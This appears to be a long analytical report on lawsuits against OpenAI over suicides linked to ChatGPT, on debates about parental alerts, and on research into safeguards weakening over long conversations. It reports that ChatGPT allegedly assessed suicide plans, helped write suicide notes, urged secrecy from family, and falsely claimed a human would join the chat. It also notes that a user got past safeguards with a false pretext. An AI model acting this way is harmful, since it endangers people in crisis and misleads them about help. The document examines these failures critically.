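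The rise in flags is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Adam was writing far more. According to the complaint, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. At 300 messages a day, or 2,100 a week, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless messages would produce about 21 flags a week for a user who never mentioned suicide. A company that counted flags alone would therefore pick out many people who simply write a lot.

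The scores are better evidence, because if a score of 50 per cent means an even chance that a message concerns self-harm, more than 90 of the 181 messages above that level should actually concern it. Adam also told ChatGPT plainly and repeatedly that he intended to end his life. A system that considered the whole account could have recognised the danger without relying on any single score.

The classifier also made at least one serious mistake. It scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0 per cent for self-harm, although his parents say the photograph was directly related to his plan. Yet according to the complaint, the same system was up to 99.8 per cent accurate. A higher score might have changed little, because OpenAI described no process at that time for passing self-harm conversations to a human reviewer.

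### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to the company, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

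The 100 referrals are hard to interpret without the conversations around them. ChatGPT mentioned suicide about 13 times for every referral, but the two counts measure different things, and one reply can mention the word several times. It matters more whether the referrals came when the danger was greatest and whether the same replies also contained harmful material. A referral does little good if the next message discourages the person from talking to his mother.

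OpenAI's third argument, quoted by TechSpot, is that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. Under OpenAI's terms, users may not seek advice on self-harm and should not rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or factual information.

"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in that list, because OpenAI had written rules, with sample replies, for users who talked about suicide, so it clearly expected such conversations. The terms could still help the company argue that others share responsibility. But a ban on asking for help with self-harm is a poor safety measure, because it is least likely to deter the people it is meant to protect. Adam was also a minor, and Californian law generally lets minors disown their contracts.

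OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. That choice suggests the Raines are not relying on secrecy to protect their version of events. OpenAI's fuller account of Adam's life may still change how a jury sees particular messages.

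### What the Raines have to prove

The Raines' first claim is strict liability for a defective design, which means they do not have to prove carelessness. They have to show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective when it reached Adam, that he used it in a foreseeable way, and that the defect was a substantial factor in his death.

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that nobody expects a homework helper to become a child's confidant and then help him plan his death. Under the second, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

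Under the second test, a court would consider whether a safer design was feasible. The Raines say it was, since ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. They want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user discusses self-harm or suicide methods. The copyright comparison shows that OpenAI could enforce a firm refusal, but recognising a request for a book is easier than judging a troubled teenager's state of mind over several months. Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that ending a conversation can do harm. The complaint includes a gentler alternative from a group of clinicians, who wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 proposing that ChatGPT immediately tell a suicidal user that it is not human, and direct the person to someone trusted and to a crisis line.

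OpenAI may be able to defeat the Raines' two strict liability claims without defending ChatGPT's design, because strict liability covers products but generally not services. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the company describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. If the court agreed, the Raines would lose those two claims but keep their negligence claims.

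The second claim is failure to warn. The Raines must show that OpenAI knew of a danger, or could have known of it from the science of the time, and that ordinary users would not have recognised it. They must also show that the lack of a warning contributed to the death. They rely partly on the company's admission, published on the day they sued, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The admission dates from August 2025, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew in April, though the company said it had learned this "over time".

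The Raines bring two negligence claims over OpenAI's conduct, one about ChatGPT's design and the other about missing warnings. For each, they have to prove that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach was a substantial factor in his death. Evidence of rushed testing matters most here, because a jury would consider what a careful company would have done before the launch.

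The duty itself may be in dispute. In 1988 the California Supreme Court declined to hold counsellors who were not therapists legally responsible for failing to refer a young man to professionals before his suicide. The counsellors in that case were pastors at his church. OpenAI could argue that a general chatbot has no greater duty than a pastor. The Raines have a good reply, because they allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse as well as failing to help.

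The wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the parents' own losses, including the loss of Adam's companionship and the cost of his funeral. The survival action covers claims Adam could have brought had he lived, including for his suffering. The parents must still prove an underlying wrong and that it was connected to his death. They also seek punitive damages, alleging conscious disregard for the safety of young users.

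The remaining claim uses California's law against unfair business practices. The Raines argue that OpenAI violated the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide, and that it practised psychology without a licence. The requirement that the act be deliberate is a serious obstacle, because a language model has no legal intent of its own and the plaintiffs would have to attribute intent to OpenAI. Under this claim they seek a refund of Adam's subscription and a court order that would require age verification, alerts to parents and quarterly independent audits, among other changes.

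OpenAI could also invoke the constitutional protection of free speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks says that even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, it is not automatically protected. The article also reports the opposing argument that creators should not fear liability for the harmful behaviour of a tiny fraction of their audience. That argument applies better to a novel or a song than to replies written for one person who has just disclosed a suicide plan.

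OpenAI could also cite Section 230 in its defence, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. It seems a poor fit, because OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) treats both the speech question and Section 230 as unsettled.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

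Causation is the hardest part of the Raines' case. A California jury would ask whether OpenAI's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in Adam's death, meaning that it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. It doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. But conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the jury would have to consider whether Adam, with the same history, would still have died if ChatGPT had responded properly.

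A death after conversations with a chatbot is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. In September 2025 Altman made a rough guess that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die by suicide. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it will inevitably have talked with many people who later die, including some whom it helped and some whom no reply would have saved. The Raines have to connect particular replies with Adam's death.

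Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence for OpenAI because they make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But they do not show that its replies made no difference, and someone already at risk may be more easily harmed by bad advice. Adam also told ChatGPT about his history, which weakens any claim that the danger was impossible to foresee.

The information about methods that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam links its replies to his death more directly. Adam might have found the same information elsewhere, as OpenAI could argue, but clinicians limit access to the means of suicide because obstacles and delay can save lives, even when a determined person could get round them. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT also applied the information to Adam's own plan.

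The replies that favoured secrecy may be even stronger evidence. Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, so he was still ambivalent, and his family was in the same house. If ChatGPT had encouraged him to tell one of them that day, they would have had a realistic chance to intervene. Nobody can say whether he would have followed the advice. OpenAI can also point to his statement that he had already reached out to people, and the full transcripts may show that ChatGPT urged him to do so on other days.

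The warning claims are probably the weakest on causation. The design claim can rely on ChatGPT's replies themselves, while the warning claims need a longer chain of events. Adam's parents would have had to see a warning about emotional reliance, take it seriously, look at how he was using ChatGPT and act in time. Each step is plausible, but if each had an independent 70 per cent chance, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent, well short of more likely than not.

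The Raines also face a legal difficulty because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Courts have made exceptions, for instance where the wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse, or where the defendant had taken charge of the person's care. The Raines might argue that their case fits an exception, or that a suicide cannot break the chain when it is the harm the safeguards existed to prevent. Courts have little experience applying these rules to chatbots.

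OpenAI has made a related argument in a very different case, about a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That would be harder to argue about Adam, who stated his intentions openly. Even then, the court may have to decide whether OpenAI knew what a message said if ChatGPT processed it but nobody at the company read it.

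Juries have recently accepted that the design of an online product can harm children. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors. The young people in those cases also had other influences in their lives, so the verdicts make it less likely that a jury would reject the Raines' case merely because Adam had other troubles, though they do not establish what caused his death.

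The published evidence gives the Raines a credible argument that ChatGPT's replies contributed to Adam's death. OpenAI's best chance is to show from the full record that ChatGPT gave harmful replies less often, or tried more persistently to get him help, than the complaint suggests.

### From one lawsuit to 33

In November 2025, the month of the BBC's report on Viktoria, two American legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. They had earlier brought Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. Four of the suits concerned people who had died: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. In the other three, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin sued over psychological harm to themselves.

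Shamblin's parents go further than the Raines on intent. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that OpenAI deliberately aided and encouraged suicide through its design of ChatGPT. They say that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thinking and displayed a message about handing him over to a human, although no human joined the conversation. If that is true, the message was worse than no referral, because it could lead a person in crisis to wait for help that was not coming.

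On 14 November the lawyers in the seven suits asked the California courts to handle their cases and the Raines' together, arguing that all eight involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes a breakdown from their motion. Five of the eight were wrongful death cases, two involved minors, and four pleaded negligence per se, a theory under which breaking a protective law can itself establish negligence.

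OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The Raines may have feared delay, since they had sued more than two months before the others. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 cases into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 and paused them until a judge was assigned to run the proceeding. The pause stopped any further challenges to the legal basis of the claims.

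Coordination lets one judge decide the questions that the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product and whether the law protects its replies as speech. It also spares OpenAI from producing the same documents in each case. Causation must still be decided case by case, because each person had a different history and different conversations. A ruling for the Raines on the shared questions would help the other families, but they would still have to prove what happened in their own cases.

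The proceeding soon grew. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published that February, OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect a number of new cases. It asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the proceeding and Microsoft was also a defendant. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together without undue delay.

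In October the organisation now called Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) apparently describes the same case. On 1 December it put the number of coordinated lawsuits at 33, nearly three times the February total. The increase shows that more people believe ChatGPT harmed them or a relative, and that more lawyers are willing to take their cases, but it does not measure how often ChatGPT causes harm.

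As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death, and no settlement or trial date seems to have been announced. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a recent report from the San Francisco court, still presents the company's liability as an open question.

OpenAI argued that a related federal suit over a murder-suicide should be paused or dismissed because a similar case was pending in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April 2026, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. His ruling allowed the claims to continue but did not decide whether they were true.

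### The suits by American states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman and several OpenAI companies as defendants and objects to what OpenAI tells parents about its parental controls. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. The suits shared lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

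The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include chatbots that assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. They also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make people dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Some of their other concerns, such as bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, have little to do with cases like Adam's.

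The states may have an easier task than the Raines. To show that OpenAI misled the public about safety, a state has to prove what the company claimed and that the claims were false or misleading. It generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Internal test results could therefore matter more in these suits than one person's medical history. A win for the states could bring penalties or changes to ChatGPT, but it would not establish why Adam died.

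These cases will also proceed in nine state courts, under different laws. Judges may reach conflicting conclusions about the same statements by OpenAI, and the company may prefer a general settlement to nine separate cases. In August 2026, Meta reached a settlement over teenagers' use of social media, which Bernard and Hendrix suggest may have encouraged the attorneys general to pursue OpenAI.

### Adam's case and Viktoria's

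The replies that Adam's parents describe closely resemble those the BBC published. In both cases, ChatGPT reportedly assessed a suicide plan, offered help with a note and presented itself as a companion while steering the user away from their mother. Both users had confided in it for months. Viktoria was probably using GPT-4o, as Adam was. Adam wrote in English and Viktoria in Russian, so language alone cannot explain the failures.

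OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, while the BBC found no referral in Viktoria's conversations. If both accounts are correct, a model that often refers users to help can still give harmful replies.

Adam was a child, and his parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. If so, OpenAI's failure to involve an adult would be harder to defend. Viktoria was 20, and alerting her mother without her consent would have raised much greater privacy concerns. ChatGPT could have encouraged either of them to speak to a parent, even if it contacted no one itself.

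Svitlana's complaint to OpenAI's customer support had produced no findings after four months. The Raines sued, and within three months OpenAI had to respond formally and had submitted the chat transcripts. A court can order a company to produce internal records and make its employees testify. Viktoria's survival would not necessarily have prevented her from suing, since three of the seven plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits were also alive. But suing an American company from Poland would be more expensive and difficult.

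Viktoria showed the messages to her mother and then agreed to see a psychiatrist, while Adam's parents found his conversations only when they searched his devices after his death. This difference is consistent with his parents' argument that secrecy made his situation more dangerous, but comparing two people with different histories cannot prove it.

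## Sophie Rottenberg and Luca Walker: deaths despite partial safeguards

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, although ChatGPT had told her several times to seek help. It never did so with Viktoria in the conversations the BBC described. Sophie was 29 and had worked on public health policy in Washington. In autumn 2024, anxious and sleeping badly, she moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist and doctors.

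Her mother, Laura Reiley, searched Sophie's phone, emails, voice memos and journals for an explanation. She told The Times that she did not think of ChatGPT (*My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life*, AI Incident Database, 2025). That July, Sophie's best friend looked at her laptop and found that Sophie had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry. A ready-made prompt circulating online had given the chatbot the role of a therapist.

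The evidence is fuller than in Viktoria's case. Reiley, a journalist, described the conversations in a New York Times essay, available as AI Incident Database's *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). A year later she gave the log of nearly 1,800 pages to the American broadcaster NPR, whose story appeared as MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). NPR showed the log to a psychologist, so at least one outside expert has read the conversations, but the public has seen only the passages that Reiley and NPR chose.

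### What "Harry" advised

Sophie mostly used ChatGPT for recipes, job applications and puppy names. She also asked it about sleep, mood and medication. Reiley was furious that it answered the medical questions as if it were a qualified professional.

When Sophie disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and set out a six-step plan. It advised her to see a therapist, consider medication and write a safety plan listing her triggers, ways of coping and emergency contacts. It also gave her the 988 number and, at some point, advised her to limit her access to means of harming herself. In early November she told it that she planned to end her life but did not want to, because of what her death would do to her family. It urged her to contact someone immediately.

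Scripps News reported in WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final* that Sophie had told ChatGPT not to refer her to anyone and that it appeared to have obeyed. But the log shows referrals, so if she gave that instruction, ChatGPT did not follow it consistently.

The May 2024 rules that the Raines criticise applied to these conversations, and the published evidence suggests that ChatGPT mostly gave the sympathy and crisis resources the rules required. Unlike Viktoria's transcripts, its advice to Sophie therefore raises the question of whether a chatbot that gives the recommended advice has done enough.

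Reiley says ChatGPT never assessed how likely Sophie was to act, which she thinks any competent therapist would have done. The reply to the November message, as Reiley published it, contains no question about how soon Sophie might act or whether anyone was with her. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read the log, told NPR that the chatbot responded to Sophie's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had started that morning and what had happened just before, to learn what triggered them. ChatGPT instead told Sophie to work out her triggers herself.

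ChatGPT also missed the most important thing Sophie told it about her care. She wrote that she was seeing a therapist but not being honest with her, and that she did not plan to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts. Advice to see a therapist is of little use to someone who is hiding the problem from the therapist she already has. Whiteside said this called for a conversation about why Sophie was hiding it. She saw shame in the log that ChatGPT did not recognise or question, and thought it could have told Sophie that many people in the same situation had found someone to trust.

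Reiley suspects that her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points. A person in crisis may well be unable to carry out a six-step plan alone. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human being. It is not known whether Sophie ever contacted 988.

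### Her last letter

ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for Sophie, but later it helped her with the letter she left for her parents. No reading of OpenAI's rules could justify that help. The accounts differ on how much it contributed. Reiley wrote in her essay that Sophie had asked it to improve her note, hoping to lessen her parents' pain. NPR, after reading the log, reported that ChatGPT wrote the note. Reiley had noticed that the letter did not sound like her daughter.

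ChatGPT wrote a suicide note for Viktoria although she had not wanted to write one, whereas Sophie asked for help with hers. Language models routinely polish any text they receive, which makes the reply to Sophie easier to explain but no safer. Asking for help with a suicide note is itself a sign of preparation, and a therapist would have treated the request as an emergency. The system also had a record of its refusals, which showed that it had already detected the danger. OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments.

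### What a therapist would have had to do

Reiley's main argument is about duty. She wrote that human therapists work under codes of ethics that limit confidentiality and put preventing suicide first. When a patient discloses thoughts like Sophie's, the therapist normally interrupts the session, goes through a checklist and makes a safety plan. A therapist might also have encouraged Sophie to go into hospital or had her committed against her will. Reiley asked whether developers should have programmed Harry to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. She also proposed a milder measure, in which the chatbot would withhold other advice until the user had completed a safety plan.

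Dan Gerl, a lawyer quoted by WKBW, went further, saying that the law requires a counsellor to report a patient who talks about self-harm. American law is less uniform. In 1978 a California appeals court declined to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she might take her own life, although he still had to take reasonable steps to prevent her suicide. Reiley is right that a therapist would have had to do something, but that would not necessarily have included telling Sophie's parents.

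Reiley acknowledges a harder problem for the argument. Sophie had a human therapist with these duties, and the therapist did not know she was suicidal. Reiley thinks her daughter may have kept quiet because she feared being sent to hospital. If so, the therapist's power to intervene was part of the reason Sophie did not tell the therapist.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, Sophie's friend, therapist or parents would have learned more about her distress, and that she might be alive. Reiley has also said that nobody can know whether Sophie would have confided in a person instead. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide prevention website, responded to the essay by arguing that hiding suicidal thoughts is common. People hid them from their families long before chatbots existed, so Sophie's secrecy alone is weak evidence against ChatGPT.

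According to the essay, Sophie told her parents in December that she was suicidal but assured them that they need not worry. Reiley's later interviews give the impression that nobody around Sophie knew, but in them she mainly describes how much Sophie understated her condition. An alert to her parents in early November might not have saved her, but they would have learned roughly a month sooner that she was suicidal, and they would have known that she had a plan. They would then have had a reason to doubt her reassurances in December.

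### The dispute over alerts

Other parents have made the same complaint as Reiley. Maria Raine, whose son Adam also told ChatGPT about his plans, objected that it knew he was suicidal and did nothing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. A Canadian mother has since sued OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal thoughts and failed to intervene over 18 months, as IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports. The claim that it failed to intervene may be harder to win on, because American law seldom requires anyone to rescue a stranger. The moral case for a duty to intervene is stronger than the legal one, because someone who has listened to a person's suicidal thoughts for months is not much like a stranger.

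The first argument against alerts is that they threaten privacy. Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) argued that public anger over Adam's death had led OpenAI to announce that it would spy on users and report them to the police. This was wrong about suicidal users at the time, since OpenAI had said that it referred only threats to other people, not self-harm cases. But the privacy concern is reasonable, because a company has to monitor private conversations to send alerts, and it could later use those conversations for other purposes. Altman has pointed out that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal privilege that protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer.

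ChatGPT has so many users that even a very accurate classifier would raise many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR applied this to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people. A classifier that found all of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the other users would still flag about 900,000 people by mistake, and two in five alerts would be false. A mistaken alert could reveal private thoughts to a parent, partner or employer, and in some homes it could put the user in danger.

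Human reviewers could remove many of these errors, but spending ten minutes on each of the 1.35 million correct flags would take 225,000 hours a week. That would require more than 5,600 full-time reviewers, far more than the tiny team that the Pulitzer Center described. OpenAI could restrict review to the most urgent cases, which would surely have included Sophie's November message. Research cited in Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) gives this approach some support, since it suggests that common chatbots respond better to very low and very high suicide risk than to the levels in between.

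Even if OpenAI flagged people correctly, most of them would not be about to die. If Altman's rough guess of 1,500 deaths a week among people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT is close, roughly one in 900 of those flagged would die that week. A police visit could seriously harm the others, while a call from a friend or counsellor would probably help them, so much of the disagreement about alerts is about who would receive them.

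Some users would also stop confiding in chatbots, because any alert threatens their privacy. Members of Samaritans' panel of people with experience of suicide or self-harm said that chatbots were private and felt less judgmental than people, which made it easier to open up. Samaritans also warns that chatbots may fail to recognise concealed suicidal thoughts, so users who became more guarded would be harder to help.

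The strength of this objection depends on what users would lose by not confiding in the chatbot. Suppose a fifth of suicidal users stopped confiding in it because it could alert someone. The alerts would still do more good than harm if each of the other users gained more than a quarter of what each user who stopped lost. The fifth is hypothetical, since nobody seems to have measured the real proportion. But someone who loses only a list of coping methods and a telephone number loses little, and if Reiley is right that the chatbot replaced human confidants, some people might be better off not confiding in it. The objection would be stronger against a chatbot that reliably kept people safe.

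The case for alerts is strongest for minors, because a parent usually has a right and a duty to protect a child of 13, though there are exceptions where the home is the source of danger. The alerts also have to reach parents, and Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported on findings that OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers had not notified them. An adult like Sophie has a much stronger claim to decide who is told. Consent given in advance is a compromise, which OpenAI adopted in May 2026 through an optional feature called Trusted Contact.

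A chatbot could also bring in a person without telling the family. Wilcox would like a trained counsellor to be able to join the conversation and ask what is going on. Whiteside, interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025), wanted AI companies to help pay for crisis services so that staff were ready to take direct handoffs. She also proposed that a chatbot asked to play a therapist should decline and help the user think of someone to talk to. For adults, a live handoff seems the best of these options because a person can assess the danger, the user still decides whether to accept help, and a false alarm results in little more than an unwanted offer.

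### Luca Walker's inquest

None of this would necessarily have helped Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire whose inquest British media reported in March 2026. Unlike Sophie, who told ChatGPT the truth about her intentions, Luca got past its safeguards with a false explanation.

An inquest in England establishes who died, and how, when and where. It cannot decide whether a company is legally liable, so Luca's inquest does not settle whether OpenAI was at fault. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths and the coroner believes that someone should act, the coroner must send a report to whoever has the power to reduce the risk. The risk need not have contributed to the death being investigated, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* (2026). The recipient has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, or to explain why it will do nothing. The coroner cannot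 recommend particular measures, judge the response or enforce any action.

No report of this kind about Luca appears to have been published. As of May 2026, there was none in a Courts and Tribunals Judiciary list where one would probably have appeared. This is only weak evidence that no coroner wrote one, because new reports no longer carry the categories that such lists depend on, and another report in the same list was published more than eight months after its date.

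Another coroner, Edmund Gritt in South London, had already used this power against a technology company when he wrote to Google in October 2025 after the death of another 16-year-old. His report, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Leo Barber* (2025), raises the concern that a child in a severe mental health crisis could reach online material that reinforced his decision to end his life. Gritt also noted that the police could examine the boy's online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. The same difficulty arises in deaths involving chatbots. Sophie's family found her conversations by luck, and if a family cannot open an account, a coroner may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

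### Believing what a user says

A chatbot has only the text, so it cannot check why someone wants to know something. Most people who give a reason are probably telling the truth, and a model that treated every explanation as a lie would insult many of them and still miss some dishonest users.

The chatbot doesn't need to detect the lie, however, if it withholds the dangerous information from everyone. Under the five-step standard, the chatbot should therefore withhold information on means whatever reason the person gives. It can still explain warning signs, treatment or how to help a friend, and health professionals who need more can get it from a professional source. Honest users lose some convenience, but a person in danger who has given a false reason may gain time. That time matters so much more than the convenience that withholding the information makes sense even if only a very small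 share of explanations are false.

The model can also compare the explanation with the rest of the conversation. A reason that would be plausible from a stranger is much less plausible from someone who described despair an hour earlier, and asking directly how the person is feeling hardly burdens an honest user. OpenAI said in an NPR story carried by MPR News in August 2026 that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time. Testers have since examined how newer models handle stated purposes. If a user has revealed nothing else, the model has nothing to compare the explanation with, and only the fixed rule on means offers protection.

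### Three failures and their remedies

ChatGPT assessed Viktoria's plan even though her purpose was clear. Better training and a classifier that reliably blocked such replies could have prevented that without anyone contacting her mother. The same measures would have stopped ChatGPT from helping with Sophie's letter, but her parents would still not have known about her November plan. She needed a system that could alert someone or bring a counsellor into the conversation, which would have required OpenAI to hire staff, obtain consent and work with crisis services. More suspicion of users would not have helped Sophie, because she was candid with the chatbot from the start.

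An alert would have depended on ChatGPT detecting the danger. If the system accepts an innocent explanation, it will probably classify the conversation as low risk and send no alert. Alerts could even make this failure more common, because users who know that a parent may be told the truth have a motive to invent such an explanation. A company that introduces alerts should therefore tighten its limits on information about suicide methods at the same time.

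## Why safeguards fail: tests of long conversations and of other languages

Viktoria told ChatGPT openly that she was thinking about suicide. She gave it no false explanation, so the reasons for its failures must differ from those in Luca Walker's case. She wrote to it in Russian for up to six hours a day, whereas most safety tests put a single question to a model in English, as *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) points out. A model can pass such a test and still be unsafe for someone who uses it as she did.

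### What OpenAI admitted about long conversations

OpenAI said in a statement on 26 August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT refers a user to a crisis line at the first sign of suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation gives a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

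The admission is credible because it hurt OpenAI's position, but the company gave no failure rate, no cause and no conversation length at which the trouble starts. "Degrade" is also slightly misleading, because the trained model stays the same throughout a chat and only the text it receives changes.

OpenAI added that it was researching ways to keep ChatGPT's behaviour reliable across conversations, so that it could still respond properly if someone disclosed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. This matters for Viktoria's case because the BBC did not say whether her six hours a day were spent in one long conversation or many short ones.

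### How length could do harm

At the start of a chat, the model's input is the developer's instructions and one message, which is close to the short examples that developers mostly use in safety training. After several hundred messages, most of the input is the conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and the most likely continuation is more of the same. If those replies have been intimate and agreeable for weeks, the model is unlikely to suddenly switch to a plain question about suicide.

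The user also changes over the course of a conversation. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen with depression. Someone writes that everything is hopeless, and the chatbot replies that withdrawing from people is understandable. The person feels understood, withdraws further and returns with a bleaker message, which the chatbot validates again. Someone who fears abandonment comes to rely more on a chatbot that strongly reassures them, and asks it for more reassurance. Each reply might look kind on its own. In the extracts from Viktoria's conversations, ChatGPT both accepts her hopelessness and promises to stay with her, but the extracts leave out most of her messages, so they cannot show whether such a loop developed.

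Safeguards may also fail at a constant rate, so that people who send more messages see more failures. To show that length itself is dangerous, a test has to find that the failure rate rises during a conversation, and separate the effect of the earlier text from the effect of the user's messages becoming more desperate.

### Tests with simulated patients

In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), Cheng, Kang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with simulated patients in distress. Another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the 50 patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. Each conversation ended after 20 turns (a turn is one message and its reply), or sooner if the chatbot crossed a boundary. It crossed one if it guaranteed that all would be well, acted as a professional, encouraged exclusive reliance on itself, confirmed a harmful belief, condoned self-harm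 or gave direct medical advice. The paper reports 150 tests, but its percentages suggest that the team ran 150 in each of two versions.

In one version, the patient followed a script that slowly became more demanding. DeepSeek-Chat crossed a boundary in 98 per cent of these conversations, Gemini in 86 per cent and Grok in 78 per cent, on average at turn 9.21. In the other version, the patient adjusted each message to the chatbot's last reply and exploited any weakness. All three models crossed a boundary in 88 per cent of these conversations, on average at turn 4.64.

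A single-question test would have missed most of these failures, but it is less clear whether the length of the conversations caused them. If every reply had the same 9.8 per cent chance of crossing a boundary, about 87 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.902^20) would fail within 20 turns, which matches the average failure rate the team found with scripted patients. The first failure would then come at about turn 7 on average, but it actually came after turn 9, so the risk does seem to have risen as the conversations went on. That could be because the scripts became more demanding. When the patient pressed harder from the start, the models failed in half as many turns.

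Most of the failures were also unlike those in Viktoria's case. About half were excessive reassurance, such as a promise that the person would definitely be fine. Replies that encouraged the person to rely only on the chatbot, which is closer to what ChatGPT wrote to Viktoria, made up 12.1 per cent, and few replies condoned self-harm.

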